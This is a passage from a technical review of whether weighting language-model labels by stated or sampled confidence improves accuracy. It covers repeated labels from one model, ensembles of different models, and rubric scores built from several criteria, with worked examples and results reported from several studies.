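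The 5.2-point gain from the numerical score is several times what Taubenfeld and colleagues found for stated confidence. The eight tasks in the main experiments had between 1,000 and 1,600 items in total. If the votes used the same items, the standard error of a difference between two votes would be at most about 1.9 points. The gain from the numerical score is therefore probably too large to be sampling error, but the 2.2-point gain from the phrases could easily be chance.

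Zhang and colleagues credit the greater variety of the numerical scores. The entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly the model used the scale, was 1.69, compared with 0.44 for the phrases. An entropy of 0.44 means the model used one phrase for most of its answers, so most labels in that vote had the same weight and weighting could do little to change the result.

The numerical scores could have changed many more votes. But each vote used its own prompt, so the experiment can't show how much of the 5.2 points came from the weights. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and advise testing stated confidence on a task before using it there.

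### From reasoning questions to attributes

The method is easy to apply to attributes. A researcher can have the model label some checked posts ten times each, calculate within-question discrimination for each attribute, and tune the temperature on those posts. How much the method would help is much less certain, because a model can fail at a reasoning question in ways that don't occur in labelling.

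Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students to look for flaws in the reasoning behind 90 answers, without telling them the model's confidence. All the answers came from cases where the weighted and unweighted votes disagreed. The students found flaws in 67% of the low-confidence answers and 33% of the high-confidence ones.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
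| Result not among the options | 38% | 13% |
| Unfinished calculation | 22% | 2% |
| Several candidates, none clearly chosen | 11% | 16% |

The first two flaws are typical of mathematics and exam questions, and confidence was clearly lower when they occurred. We would expect the third flaw with an ambiguous post, where "hostile" and "not hostile" are both defensible. It was no more common when confidence was low. The sample is small, about five answers against seven, but we see no sign in it that confidence helps with ambiguity.

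Discrimination was also lower on the question sets most like labelling, where the model chooses from listed options. Averaged over the nine models, P(True) discrimination was 60% on MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, and 57% on Big-Bench Hard, where many of the tasks are. It was 68% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Stated scores would probably do worse, since they discriminated less well overall.

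Yes-or-no attributes pose another difficulty because all the wrong labels for an item are the same. On a mathematics question, wrong answers are often scattered over many values, so the right one can win with 30% of the votes. With only two possible labels, the unweighted vote fails whenever most labels are wrong. This leaves more errors for weighting to correct, but it can correct one only if the right labels, though fewer, have more total weight than the wrong ones.

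Within-question discrimination can also be misleading for such attributes. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.9 when it answers "not hostile" and always 0.7 when it answers "hostile". It labels 100 difficult posts ten times each, and the labels for each post split five to five. If 80 of the posts are not hostile, the right label has the higher confidence on those 80 and the lower confidence on the other 20. Discrimination is then 80%, far above the 62.3% average for P(True), even though the confidence contains no information about any particular post.

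Weighting would label all 100 posts "not hostile". That is right for 80 of them, compared with about 50 if ties are broken at random, but it misses every hostile post. Calculating discrimination separately for hostile and non-hostile posts reveals this problem, giving 0% and 100% here. The researcher can also compare confidence weighting with a rule that gives every "not hostile" label a little more weight. Shuffling the confidences among each post's labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also removes the link between "not hostile" and high confidence.

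The savings may also disappear. By Merdjanovska and colleagues' count, ten short labels with stated scores cost as much as 17 without. In experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, an unweighted vote needed only 14.4 answers on average to match ten answers weighted by a stated score. If short labels behaved the same way, collecting more labels and counting them equally would be cheaper than asking for scores.

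## Does weighting help when different models label the same item?

Weighting can help more when the labels come from different models, because some models are more accurate than others. Most of the gain comes from giving the more accurate models more influence. In the one experiment that separates this effect from the effect of confidence in the individual label, confidence added a further two to three points.

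Models may use the confidence scale differently, so comparing their raw scores can make the combined label less accurate. Suppose two models label the tone of forum posts. Model A states a confidence of 0.95 on half the posts, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.90 on the rest, where it is right 60% of the time. Model B states 0.80 on half, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.70 on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time. If the models' labels and confidences are independent, the accuracy of the combined label depends on how the researcher settles their disagreements.

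| Rule for disagreements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Higher stated confidence | 70% |
| Random choice | 77.5% |
| Always model B | 85% |
| Higher confidence, after rescaling each model's scores to its true accuracy | 86.25% |

Weighting by stated confidence does worst because it picks A's label in every disagreement. Rescaling the scores improves the result by 16.25 points, of which 15 come from knowing that B is the better model and only 1.25 from knowing how sure each model is about a given post.

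Confidence from real models can mislead in the same way. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) had 18 models write short programs and state a confidence from 0 to 100 in each, then compared pairs of answers to the same task in which one program passed its tests and the other failed. The more confident model was right in 46.5% of pairs on HumanEval, 49.9% on MBPP and 42.4% on BigCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets of tasks, whereas choosing at random would be right in 50% on average. On BigCodeBench, models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.69.

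### Weighting each model by its accuracy

A researcher with enough checked labels can measure each model's accuracy and convert it to a log-odds weight. Without enough, the researcher can estimate accuracy from how often the models agree, an idea that goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on the error rates of human observers.

*LLM-Ensemble* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version at Walmart to label products by intended age group and gender. The method starts with an unweighted vote and measures how often each model agrees with the result. It then weights each model by *Lâ* − 1, where *L* is the number of possible values and *â* is the agreement rate, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. A model gets a weight of zero if it agrees only as often as random guessing would.

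With five models and 20,000 products per attribute, the combined labels were right for 97.9% of products on gender and 95.6% on age, compared with 95.2% and 93.4% for GPT-4, the best single model. Fang and colleagues didn't compare their method with an unweighted vote, but their figures show that the improvement over GPT-4 came almost entirely from voting and that the weights can have mattered very little. Gender had three possible values, and the five models' accuracies ranged from 79.8% to 95.2%. A model's agreement with combined labels that are 97.9% accurate can differ from its own accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so the weights must have been close to 1.86, 1.80, 1.73, 1.68 and 1.39. The two highest weights add up to 3.66 and the other three to 4.81, so no two models could outvote the other three. The weights could therefore only break two-to-two ties, in which the fifth model chose the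 remaining value.

Ai and colleagues compared their weights with an unweighted vote. They used the log-odds rule for several answer options and estimated each model's accuracy without known answers. One version finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees. The other treats a provisional combined answer as correct and scores each model against it. Both versions gave the same results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, the stronger model from each of four families.

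| Task | Items | Best single model | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote | Gain from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: which of two replies is better | 56,380 | 73.14% | 72.21% | 73.66% | 1.45 |
| MMLU: four-option exam questions | 109,820 | 91.02% | 89.32% | 90.37% | 1.05 |
| ARMMAN: whether a mother will listen to the next health message | 11,785 | 85.32% | 85.24% | 85.78% | 0.54 |

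On the two tasks with only two answers, weighting helped by breaking ties. When Ai and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with the weaker Llama 3.2 1B, the weighted vote still scored exactly 73.66% on UltraFeedback and 85.78% on ARMMAN, so the Llama model's answer evidently made no difference. The weighted vote also beat every single model, so it must have followed the majority of the other three. An unweighted vote among all four differs from that majority only when it is tied two to two. An unweighted vote among the other three would therefore have scored the same as the weighted vote, and the estimated accuracies helped only by identifying the weakest model to remove.

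The gains were larger in ensembles with weaker models, but the estimates were also less stable. On ARMMAN, an ensemble of GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 scored 72.7% with equal weights. Weights based on pairwise agreement raised this to 84.3%, but weights based on the provisional answer raised it only to 73.4%. Two other ensembles with Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 also scored exactly 84.30% with the pairwise method, which suggests that it gave Phi-4 enough weight to decide every vote. One model also seems to have dominated the vote in an ensemble with the smaller Phi-4-mini, which scored 74.5% with weighting and 75.0% without.

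The models differed much more in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), which combined nine models with at most 3 billion parameters each. The best model answered 75.0% of questions correctly and the worst 24.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The log-odds rule would give the best model about as much weight as the five weakest combined.

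Rozza and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current estimates of the models' accuracy to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be right. It then re-estimates each model's accuracy as the average probability of the answers that model gave. They did this on half of the 1,560 questions, without using the right answers, and tested the weights on the other half. They repeated the test with ten different splits. With one answer per model, the weights raised accuracy from 63.0% to 72.3%.

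That is six times the largest gain in the table from Ai and colleagues, and the models account for most of the difference. When Rozza and colleagues tried Ai and colleagues' two methods on their own multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 71.3% with one and 71.6% with the other. Rozza and colleagues' own method reached 72.4%, which isn't clearly better. Weighting by accuracy helps most when a researcher combines good models with bad ones. A researcher who knows which model is best can instead use that one alone, which here would have been 12 points more accurate than the unweighted vote.

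Using the right answers to set the weights gave no clear advantage either. Weights based on accuracy on the first half of the questions scored 73.0%, compared with 72.3% for the estimated weights. When each model contributed eight answers instead of one, the estimated weights were 0.6 points better, but the interval ran from −0.6 to 2.0 points once it allowed for re-estimating the weights on new data.

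### When the estimates go wrong

For yes-or-no attributes, you can't tell from agreement alone whether the models are mostly right or mostly wrong. Three models that are each right 80% of the time agree as often as three that are each right 20% of the time. The method therefore has to assume that most models are better than chance. With three or more possible values, this problem disappears in theory, because models that are usually wrong spread their answers over several wrong values. Rozza and colleagues prove that the accuracies can then be recovered from agreement if errors are independent and at least three models don't perform exactly at chance.

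The calculation can still settle on the wrong solution. Rozza and colleagues tested all 84 possible groups of three models. When the method treated each model's eight sampled answers as a single piece of evidence, it collapsed for 58 of the groups. In those groups it estimated that every model was usually wrong, gave them all negative weights, and got an average of 15.8% of the questions right. When it counted the answers as eight pieces of evidence, it didn't collapse for any group from the usual starting point. With only one answer per model, even the full group of nine had a bad solution that fitted the data better than the good one and scored about 9%. The method reached that solution when the starting guess for accuracy was 0.3, but not when it was 0.5 or more.

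A researcher can detect such a collapse without knowing the right answers by comparing the weighted labels with an unweighted vote. The two matched on 17% of questions in the collapsed groups, compared with 67% in the other groups.

A single accuracy figure per model also doesn't show differences between tasks and between answers. Qwen2.5-3B, the best model in this experiment, scored 76.5% on multiple-choice questions but only 57.5% on arithmetic, where one of the weakest models overall scored 74.2%. Estimating separate weights for the two tasks raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.3%. The equivalent in a labelling project would be separate weights for each attribute.

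Some models also favour one answer, which a single weight per model can't reflect. Ai and colleagues shuffled the order of the two options on ARMMAN, so each was equally likely to come first. GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time, and Qwen2.5-3B chose it 21% of the time.

### Adding confidence in each label

Rozza and colleagues also measured how much confidence adds to weights based on accuracy. They sampled eight answers from each model. One version gave the model's full weight to its most common answer. The other divided the weight in proportion to the answers, so if five answers chose one option and three chose another, the options received 5/8 and 3/8 of the weight. Dividing the weight reduces a model's influence on questions where its sampled answers differ. For yes-or-no attributes, it is equivalent to weighting each label by its confidence minus 0.5.

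| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Accuracy measured with known answers | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Vote divided among eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The last two rows use the same eight answers, so the difference between them shows the effect of confidence. Dividing the votes added 8.3 points when the models had equal weights, but only 2.8 or 2.2 points when the weights already reflected accuracy. The effects of the two kinds of weight therefore overlap, probably because the weak models were often unsure and spread their answers widely, so dividing their votes reduced their influence much as a lower weight would.

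The remaining gain is larger than most gains from weighting one model's repeated labels. It took little extra computation for the multiple-choice questions, because Rozza and colleagues drew the eight answers from token probabilities they already had. For the arithmetic problems, each model had to write eight solutions. A researcher using commercial models that don't provide token probabilities would also have to have each model answer eight times for every label.

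The best combination was only 2.0 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-3B alone (95% interval 0.5 to 3.6). Most of this gain came from the 120 arithmetic problems, where the combination was 20 points more accurate. On the two largest sets of multiple-choice questions, which made up three-quarters of the test, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of Qwen2.5-3B's. When one model is clearly the best at a labelling task, adding eight weaker ones may therefore not improve accuracy, however good the weights are.

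An experiment at Amazon is closer to ordinary labelling. In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) asked three models whether products belonged to given categories, using about 14,000 products and 12 yes-or-no tasks. The models were Claude Instant and versions of Llama2-7B and Flan-UL2 trained further on Amazon's product data. The researchers took confidence scores from token probabilities and calibrated them with up to 100 labelled examples per task, which cut Llama2's average calibration error from 0.070 to 0.038.

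They report F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of "yes" labels that are right) with recall (the share of true matches that the models find). F1 was 2.3% higher than with Llama2 alone when the vote used uncalibrated confidence, and 4.6% higher when it used calibrated confidence. But the 4.6% figure comes from the best of several calibration settings, which the researchers compared on the same data they used to report the result.

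The comparison is with Llama2 alone, so it doesn't show what an unweighted vote would have scored. With three models and two answers, summing confidences normally gives the same result as an unweighted vote, because each model's confidence in its own answer is above 0.5. Claude Instant's weight could be lower, because it didn't provide token probabilities and Hovsepian and colleagues used Llama2 to judge how likely its answers were to be right. Suppose Llama2 answers "yes" with confidence 0.9, while Claude answers "no" and Flan-UL2 answers "no" with confidence 0.7. If Llama2 gives Claude's answer a probability of 0.1, "yes" wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Llama2 has in effect voted twice, and part of the difference between this vote and an unweighted one would come from that extra influence.

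Calibration can also push a model's confidence in its own answer below 0.5 if the checked examples show that such answers are usually wrong. Calibration mostly improved recall, which rose from 3.4% to 6.6% above Llama2's, while precision rose from 0.2% to 1.2% above. This would happen if the models had been too reluctant to answer "yes" and calibration corrected that general bias, which has little to do with how hard a particular product is to label.

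### Correcting confidence as results come in

Armstrong's method, MARGIN, continuously corrects each model's stated confidence. It divides the confidence scale into three bands and keeps running averages of the model's accuracy and stated confidence in each. If a model's recent answers in a band were right 60% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 0.90, the method multiplies its next confidence score in that band by 0.60/0.90, so a stated 0.90 becomes 0.60. Until a band has enough results, the method also uses the model's record in the other bands.

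The table compares votes weighted by the stated scores with votes weighted by the corrected ones, for all 18 models together.

| Programming tasks | Stated confidence | Corrected confidence | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.5% | 95.3% | +0.8 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| MBPP | 87.9% | 92.3% | +4.3 (1.9 to 7.0) |
| BigCodeBench | 13.9% | 27.9% | +14.0 (7.9 to 20.0) |

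These gains are measured against a vote weighted by misleading scores, not against a vote with equal weights. Voting on programs also differs from voting on labels, because two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was identical. With stated confidence, the leading answers were tied on 60% to 79% of tasks. For his main results, Armstrong broke ties by a fixed order of the models' names. When he broke them at random, the gains were 8.8, 10.6 and 12.8 points, so the HumanEval result depends more on how ties are broken than on anything else. With 18 models and only a handful of possible labels, ties would be much rarer and the correction would change fewer results.

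It isn't clear how much the scores for individual programs contribute once the correction has identified the better models. Armstrong also tested a simpler method that ignores stated confidence and uses the model's accuracy over its last 200 answers. When both methods started without earlier results, MARGIN and the simpler method were about equally well calibrated on HumanEval and MBPP, but the simpler method's calibration error was 8.8 points lower on BigCodeBench. When the models moved from HumanEval to the much harder BigCodeBench, MARGIN's calibration error was 30.5 points lower than that of the simpler method, which still relied on the old successes. These tests measured only calibration, so they don't show which method would pick better answers.

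MARGIN needs a record of whether each model's answer was right, including the answers that lost the vote. When Armstrong gave it results only for the most confident model on each task, its calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points. This matters less for labelling, because one label from a person shows which models were right about that item. A project that already checks a random sample of its labels has all the information the method needs.

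### Letting a program learn how to use confidence

A researcher can train a small program to predict human labels from the models' labels and confidences, instead of choosing a formula for the weights. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, where the task was to rate how relevant a document is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. They used the same model for all eleven judges, ten with prompts describing a personality, such as very agreeable or not at all conscientious, and one without. Each judge also stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

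Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 10% of the human labels and tested it on the rest. They then trained a second forest without the confidence scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Model | Reasoning before the label | Best single judge | Forest without confidence | Forest with confidence |
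|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 0.114 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Yes | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.376 |

Confidence improved agreement in all six cases, by 0.008 to 0.043. The gain was larger when the model didn't reason first, and smallest for DeepSeek-v3, the strongest of the three models. Both forests used the same labels, so this is the clearest evidence so far that stated confidence contains information that the labels lack.

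The random forest result is weaker evidence for using confidence as a weight, because a random forest can use confidence in any way that helps predict the human label. For example, it could learn that a grade of 2 with low confidence usually corresponds to a human grade of 1. The forest would then be using confidence to refine the grade, and a confidence-weighted average wouldn't have the same effect.

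The choice of learning method mattered at least as much as including confidence. In four of the six cases, XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, did worse with confidence than the random forest did without it. Because all eleven judges were the same model, the experiment doesn't test whether a program can reconcile the confidence scales of different models.

### Mistakes that models share

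Weighting helps by shifting influence from models that are wrong to models that are right, so it helps little when most of the good models make the same mistake. Ai and colleagues identified 13,886 exam questions where at least two of their four strong models chose the same wrong answer. These were 13% of all questions but accounted for about 98% of the unweighted vote's errors, partly because a wrong answer with only one vote can rarely win. On these questions, the unweighted vote was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%, so weighting removed about 1,050 of roughly 11,500 errors.

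Adding weaker models made the weighted vote less accurate in Ai and colleagues' experiments. With all eight models, it scored 72.4% on UltraFeedback, 88.6% on MMLU and at most 85.1% on ARMMAN. A weighted vote of only the four strongest models scored higher on every task, and on MMLU and ARMMAN even their unweighted vote did. If errors were independent and the estimated accuracies correct, extra models could never make a weighted vote worse, because a weak model would get a small weight.

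Shared errors also distort the estimates of each model's accuracy, because a method that infers accuracy from agreement can count a shared error as a right answer. When Rozza and colleagues applied the two methods of Ai and colleagues to their nine models, both methods ranked the models almost perfectly but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points with one method and 10 with the other. A correct ranking is enough to give the better models more weight, but not to determine how much more.

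The usual remedy for shared errors is to choose models from different families. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that mixing families was the main source of improvement in some systems where models discuss their answers. Among the nine small models, however, mixing families made no difference to shared errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they came from the same family and 43.9% if they came from different families. Independent errors would have matched about 32% of the time in both cases. *SynthAVE*, by contrast, found clearly lower correlations between families than within them, so researchers have to measure the effect for their own models and attributes.

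Rozza and colleagues tried to correct for shared errors by making their method account for a wrong answer that several models might choose. This left the results almost unchanged with one answer per model and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points with eight answers per model.

Confidence did more than this correction to recover right answers that most models had missed. On a third of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer didn't clearly win an unweighted vote. The unweighted vote got 6.2% of these questions right, all by breaking ties. Dividing each model's vote among its eight answers, with no other weights, raised this to 37.2%, while accuracy on the questions the majority got right fell only from 100% to 96.8%. The models were evidently less confident on many of the questions the majority got wrong, although the weak models' scattered answers probably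 account for part of the gain. In Kohli's experiment with nine judges, by contrast, weights based on overall accuracy recovered very little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

The confidence of the combined label also needs correcting. Rozza and colleagues' method gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were right. The method multiplies the evidence from nine models as if their errors were independent, and it also counts each model's eight answers as separate evidence. Anyone who uses this probability in a later step, such as a score built from several attributes, should first recalibrate it on checked labels.

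## Does weighting help when different attributes are combined into one score?

Confidence can improve a score built from several attributes, but weighting by confidence is often the wrong way to use it. In the most direct test, confidence weights raised agreement with human preferences by 1.3 to 7.7 percentage points over equal weights on the same labels. That test did not include the simpler method of averaging the probabilities that each criterion is met, which in theory is better for estimating how many criteria an item meets.

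The labels in a combined score answer different questions, so a confident label for one attribute can't correct a doubtful label for another the way it could in a vote. Each attribute has an importance, which is how much it should count if its label were certainly right, and this is separate from the confidence in its label. Importance depends on the purpose of the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests its scoring software on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions for which AI researchers gave each criterion a weight from 1, for a point that would be nice to have, to 3, for a core finding. Multiplying these weights by confidence can reverse their order. A core finding labelled with confidence 0.6 would get a weight of 1.8, less than the 1.9 for a criterion of importance 2 labelled with confidence 0.95, even though the core finding would still matter more to the reader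 of the report.

Weighting attributes by reliability can also change what a score measures. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 chatbot conversations, its labels for factual accuracy matched the reference labels 87% of the time. Its ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity matched only 38% to 58% of the time, partly because those attributes have more possible values. Weights based on these figures would shift a general quality score towards factual accuracy.

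### Two responses and three criteria

Suppose a model checks two responses against three equally important criteria and gives these probabilities that each criterion is met.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Response B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The model labels a criterion "pass" if the probability is above 0.5, so B passes all three and A fails the third. The confidence in that "fail" is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55.

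| Method | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 0.67 | 1 | B |
| Confidence weights, divided by their sum | 0.78 | 1 | B |
| Log-odds weights, divided by their sum | 0.97 | 1 | B |
| Average probability of a pass | 0.78 | 0.68 | A |

B has more passes than A, although confidence in two of them is barely above chance. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a response with three passes scores 1 whatever the weights are. Weighting raises A's score because its only "fail" is doubtful, but it can't raise it above B's.

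Averaging the probabilities gives the better answer. The expected number of criteria met is 2.35 for A and 2.05 for B. If the three outcomes are independent, A meets more criteria than B 41% of the time, B meets more 20% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

The same method works when criteria differ in importance. If *wₖ* is the importance of criterion *k* and *pₖ* is the probability that the response meets it, the expected score is

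$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,p_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In an average of probabilities, confidence changes each label's value but not its weight. A doubtful label counts as roughly half a pass, whereas under confidence weighting it partly drops out of the score. For the forum post at the beginning, equal counting gave a distress score of 0.75 and confidence weighting gave 0.74. The average probability is lower, at 0.65, because the model was unsure about hostility and not quite sure about anything else.

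Unlike the log-odds vote, this formula doesn't require independent errors, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even if the labels tend to be wrong together. But the formula does require calibrated probabilities. If the model gave 0.95 to every pass and 0.05 to every fail, A would score 0.65 and B 0.95, and averaging would again rank B higher.

Sometimes the labels for different attributes matter only as evidence of one underlying quality. They then answer the same question, in a sense, so it is reasonable to give more weight to the more informative ones, as inverse-variance weighting does for ratings. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a model from educational testing in which each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. When the model predicted one label from a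 response's other labels, letting discrimination vary between criteria raised the average AUROC by only 0.7 points out of 100. However, discrimination gives each criterion a fixed weight, which doesn't vary with the confidence in each label.

### Labels, probabilities and log-odds from the same model

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the two-response example on real data. It takes the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to "Yes" and "No" for each criterion and combines them in three ways, treating all criteria as equally important. One of its datasets, PointRubric, comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and has four responses and six criteria per prompt, with reference labels from GPT-4o. The table shows how often the scores ranked all the responses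 to a prompt correctly, with responses that met more criteria ranked higher.

| What the score averages | PointRubric | RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 31.41% | 2.30% |
| Probabilities | 74.58% | 13.45% |
| Log-odds | 75.30% | 14.87% |

The gap between labels and probabilities overstates what confidence adds, because ties count as wrong, and counts out of six often tie while averages of probabilities almost never do. Still, choosing the best of several responses requires a way to break ties, and the probabilities provide one that is related to quality.

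Averaging probabilities also gives some criteria more influence than others, even when no one chose this. Suppose the model's average probability for one criterion is 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, and for another criterion 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first raises the score four times as much as meeting the second. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion's real influence on the average score is its importance multiplied by the difference between its two average probabilities.

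They then used the correct labels to rescale each criterion so that all the differences were equal. This lowered the share of correct rankings on PointRubric from 74.58% to 71.70% for probabilities and from 75.30% to 70.26% for log-odds, partly because stretching a small difference also stretches the errors around it. Letting doubtful criteria count for less therefore helped.

Log-odds are more likely to rank the better response too low when its strengths are hard to judge. Using log-odds, Fan and colleagues ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the better response's advantage lay mainly in criteria that the model separated sharply, and 86.44% when it lay in the others. An unusually kind support-forum reply could therefore rank below one that merely includes a telephone number.

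Xie and colleagues used the recommended kind of score, importance multiplied by probability, as the reward for training a model on science questions. The probabilities came from a small classifier applied to the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with this reward raised the trained model's score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from the yes-or-no labels of an 8-billion-parameter model. But the classifier's labels were much more accurate than the larger model's, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two possible labels) of 0.835 against 0.609 on similar data, so the experiment doesn't show whether using probabilities itself helped.

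### Uncertainty-aware rubric weighting

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of confidence as a weight. Its method, uncertainty-aware rubric weighting (URW), derives confidence from agreement.

The model first judges six times whether a response meets a criterion, each time with differently worded instructions and no randomness in the output. The majority answer becomes the label, and the distance *s* measures how far the six answers are from unanimity. If five answers are "yes" and one is "no", the label is "yes" and *s* is 1/6.

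To turn this distance into a weight, Pan and colleagues put about 2,000 criteria with known answers through the same six wordings. For each of these, they measured the distance *sᵢ* between the share of "yes" answers and the right answer, which is 0 if all six answers were right and 1 if all six were wrong. The weight of a new label is roughly the share of these known cases that were at least as far off:

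$$w=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s\}}{N+1}$$

Statisticians call this a conformal *p*-value, where *N* is the number of known cases. The method then divides the weights of a response's criteria by their sum, and the response's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes.

These weights can drop sharply when a single answer differs. Suppose all six answers were right in 1,600 of 2,000 known cases. A unanimous label always gets a weight of 1, but a five-to-one label gets (1 + 400)/2,001, or 0.20. One dissenting answer removes four-fifths of the weight, although five-to-one labels might well be right 90% of the time. If all six answers had been right in only half the known cases, the same label would have a weight of 0.50. The method therefore gives split labels less weight when the model is more reliable on the known cases.

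If the known cases resemble the new ones, the method guarantees that a label has, for example, at most a 10% chance of being right and also having a weight of 0.1 or less. It gives no matching guarantee for wrong labels, as Pan and colleagues point out. If the model gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings, that answer gets full weight.

The test used pairs of responses for which the preferred response was known, and ties received half credit. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first with a single label per criterion and equal weights, then with URW.

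| Benchmark | Pairs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 79.1 → 81.9 | 80.3 → 81.8 |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 63.3 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 69.2 | 63.0 → 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 387 | 72.9 → 79.2 | 74.4 → 78.6 | 73.1 → 75.7 |
| RewardBench (difficult chats) | 456 | 76.6 → 81.0 | 78.2 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 78.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 480 | 62.5 → 75.9 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 73.0 → 76.9 |

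Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by 4.7 points on average. The average gain was 6.6 points for DeepSeek, 4.5 for Qwen and 3.2 for GLM. DeepSeek's average was raised a lot by its 13.4-point gain on RewardBench 2, where it started well behind the other two.

Part of the improvement comes from better labels, since URW takes the majority of six answers and the comparison uses only one answer. Pan and colleagues therefore tested the majority labels with equal weights. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the majority labels added 1.2 points and the weights added a further 3.5. For DeepSeek on RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2% with the majority labels and to 75.9% when the weights were added. For GLM, it rose from 73.0% to 74.1% and then to 76.9%. On RubricBench, the majority labels slightly lowered accuracy for both models, so the whole gain came from the weights.

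The weights helped in every combination, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the three models judged the same pairs. Individual figures are less certain. For example, the weights added 3.5 points for GLM on ResearchQA, a difference of six pairs out of 169.

A version that used two queries per criterion instead of six worked fairly well. It took each label from one wording and used a second wording only to set the weight, which was lower if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on average.

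URW also beat four other uses of uncertainty in all 15 combinations. The closest on average was Mondrian-SCP, which gained 2.6 points over equal weights. It drops doubtful criteria, using a separate cut-off for each level of agreement. A simpler version with one cut-off gained 1.8 points. Repeating the query with some randomness and weighting by the share of votes gained 1.7 points, but lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on RM-Bench from 72.9% to 71.1%.

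The fourth rival method gained 1.3 points and seems to have had little chance of doing well. As Pan and colleagues describe it, each criterion's weight is its estimated probability of a pass. Six "yes" answers give a weight of 7/8 and six "no" answers give 1/8, so the clearest failures hardly affect the score. A response with two unanimous passes and one unanimous fail would score 0.93.

None of the methods compared with URW averages the share of "yes" answers over the criteria, although the six answers needed for that were already available. URW can't solve the two-response problem, because it gives a score of 1 to any response that passes every criterion, however doubtful the passes are. The gain of 3.5 points shows that confidence is useful for scoring, but we don't know whether averaging the shares would have produced a larger gain.

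It is also unclear why the weights helped. Every criterion had the same importance weight, and the test was whether the score matched a preference between two responses, which can happen even when some labels are wrong. People may care less about vague criteria, and a model's answers on those criteria also vary with the wording. Confidence weights would then help by reducing the influence of less important criteria. The weights also break ties between responses that pass the same number of criteria, which could explain some of the improvement. Repeating the test with importance weights set by people, and with the confidence weights shuffled among each response's criteria, would help separate these explanations.

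The choice of criteria mattered far more than the weights. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-written criteria with ones written by a model, Qwen's accuracy with equal weights fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. URW raised it to 55.1%.

Pan and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train two small models. Qwen 3 8B answered 65.7% of 198 expert-level science questions correctly when trained with URW, compared with 55.1% when trained with equal weights. For GLM 4 9B, the figures were 50.0% and 33.3%. These gains are surprisingly large given how modestly URW improved the scores. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

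### When "confidence" means relevance

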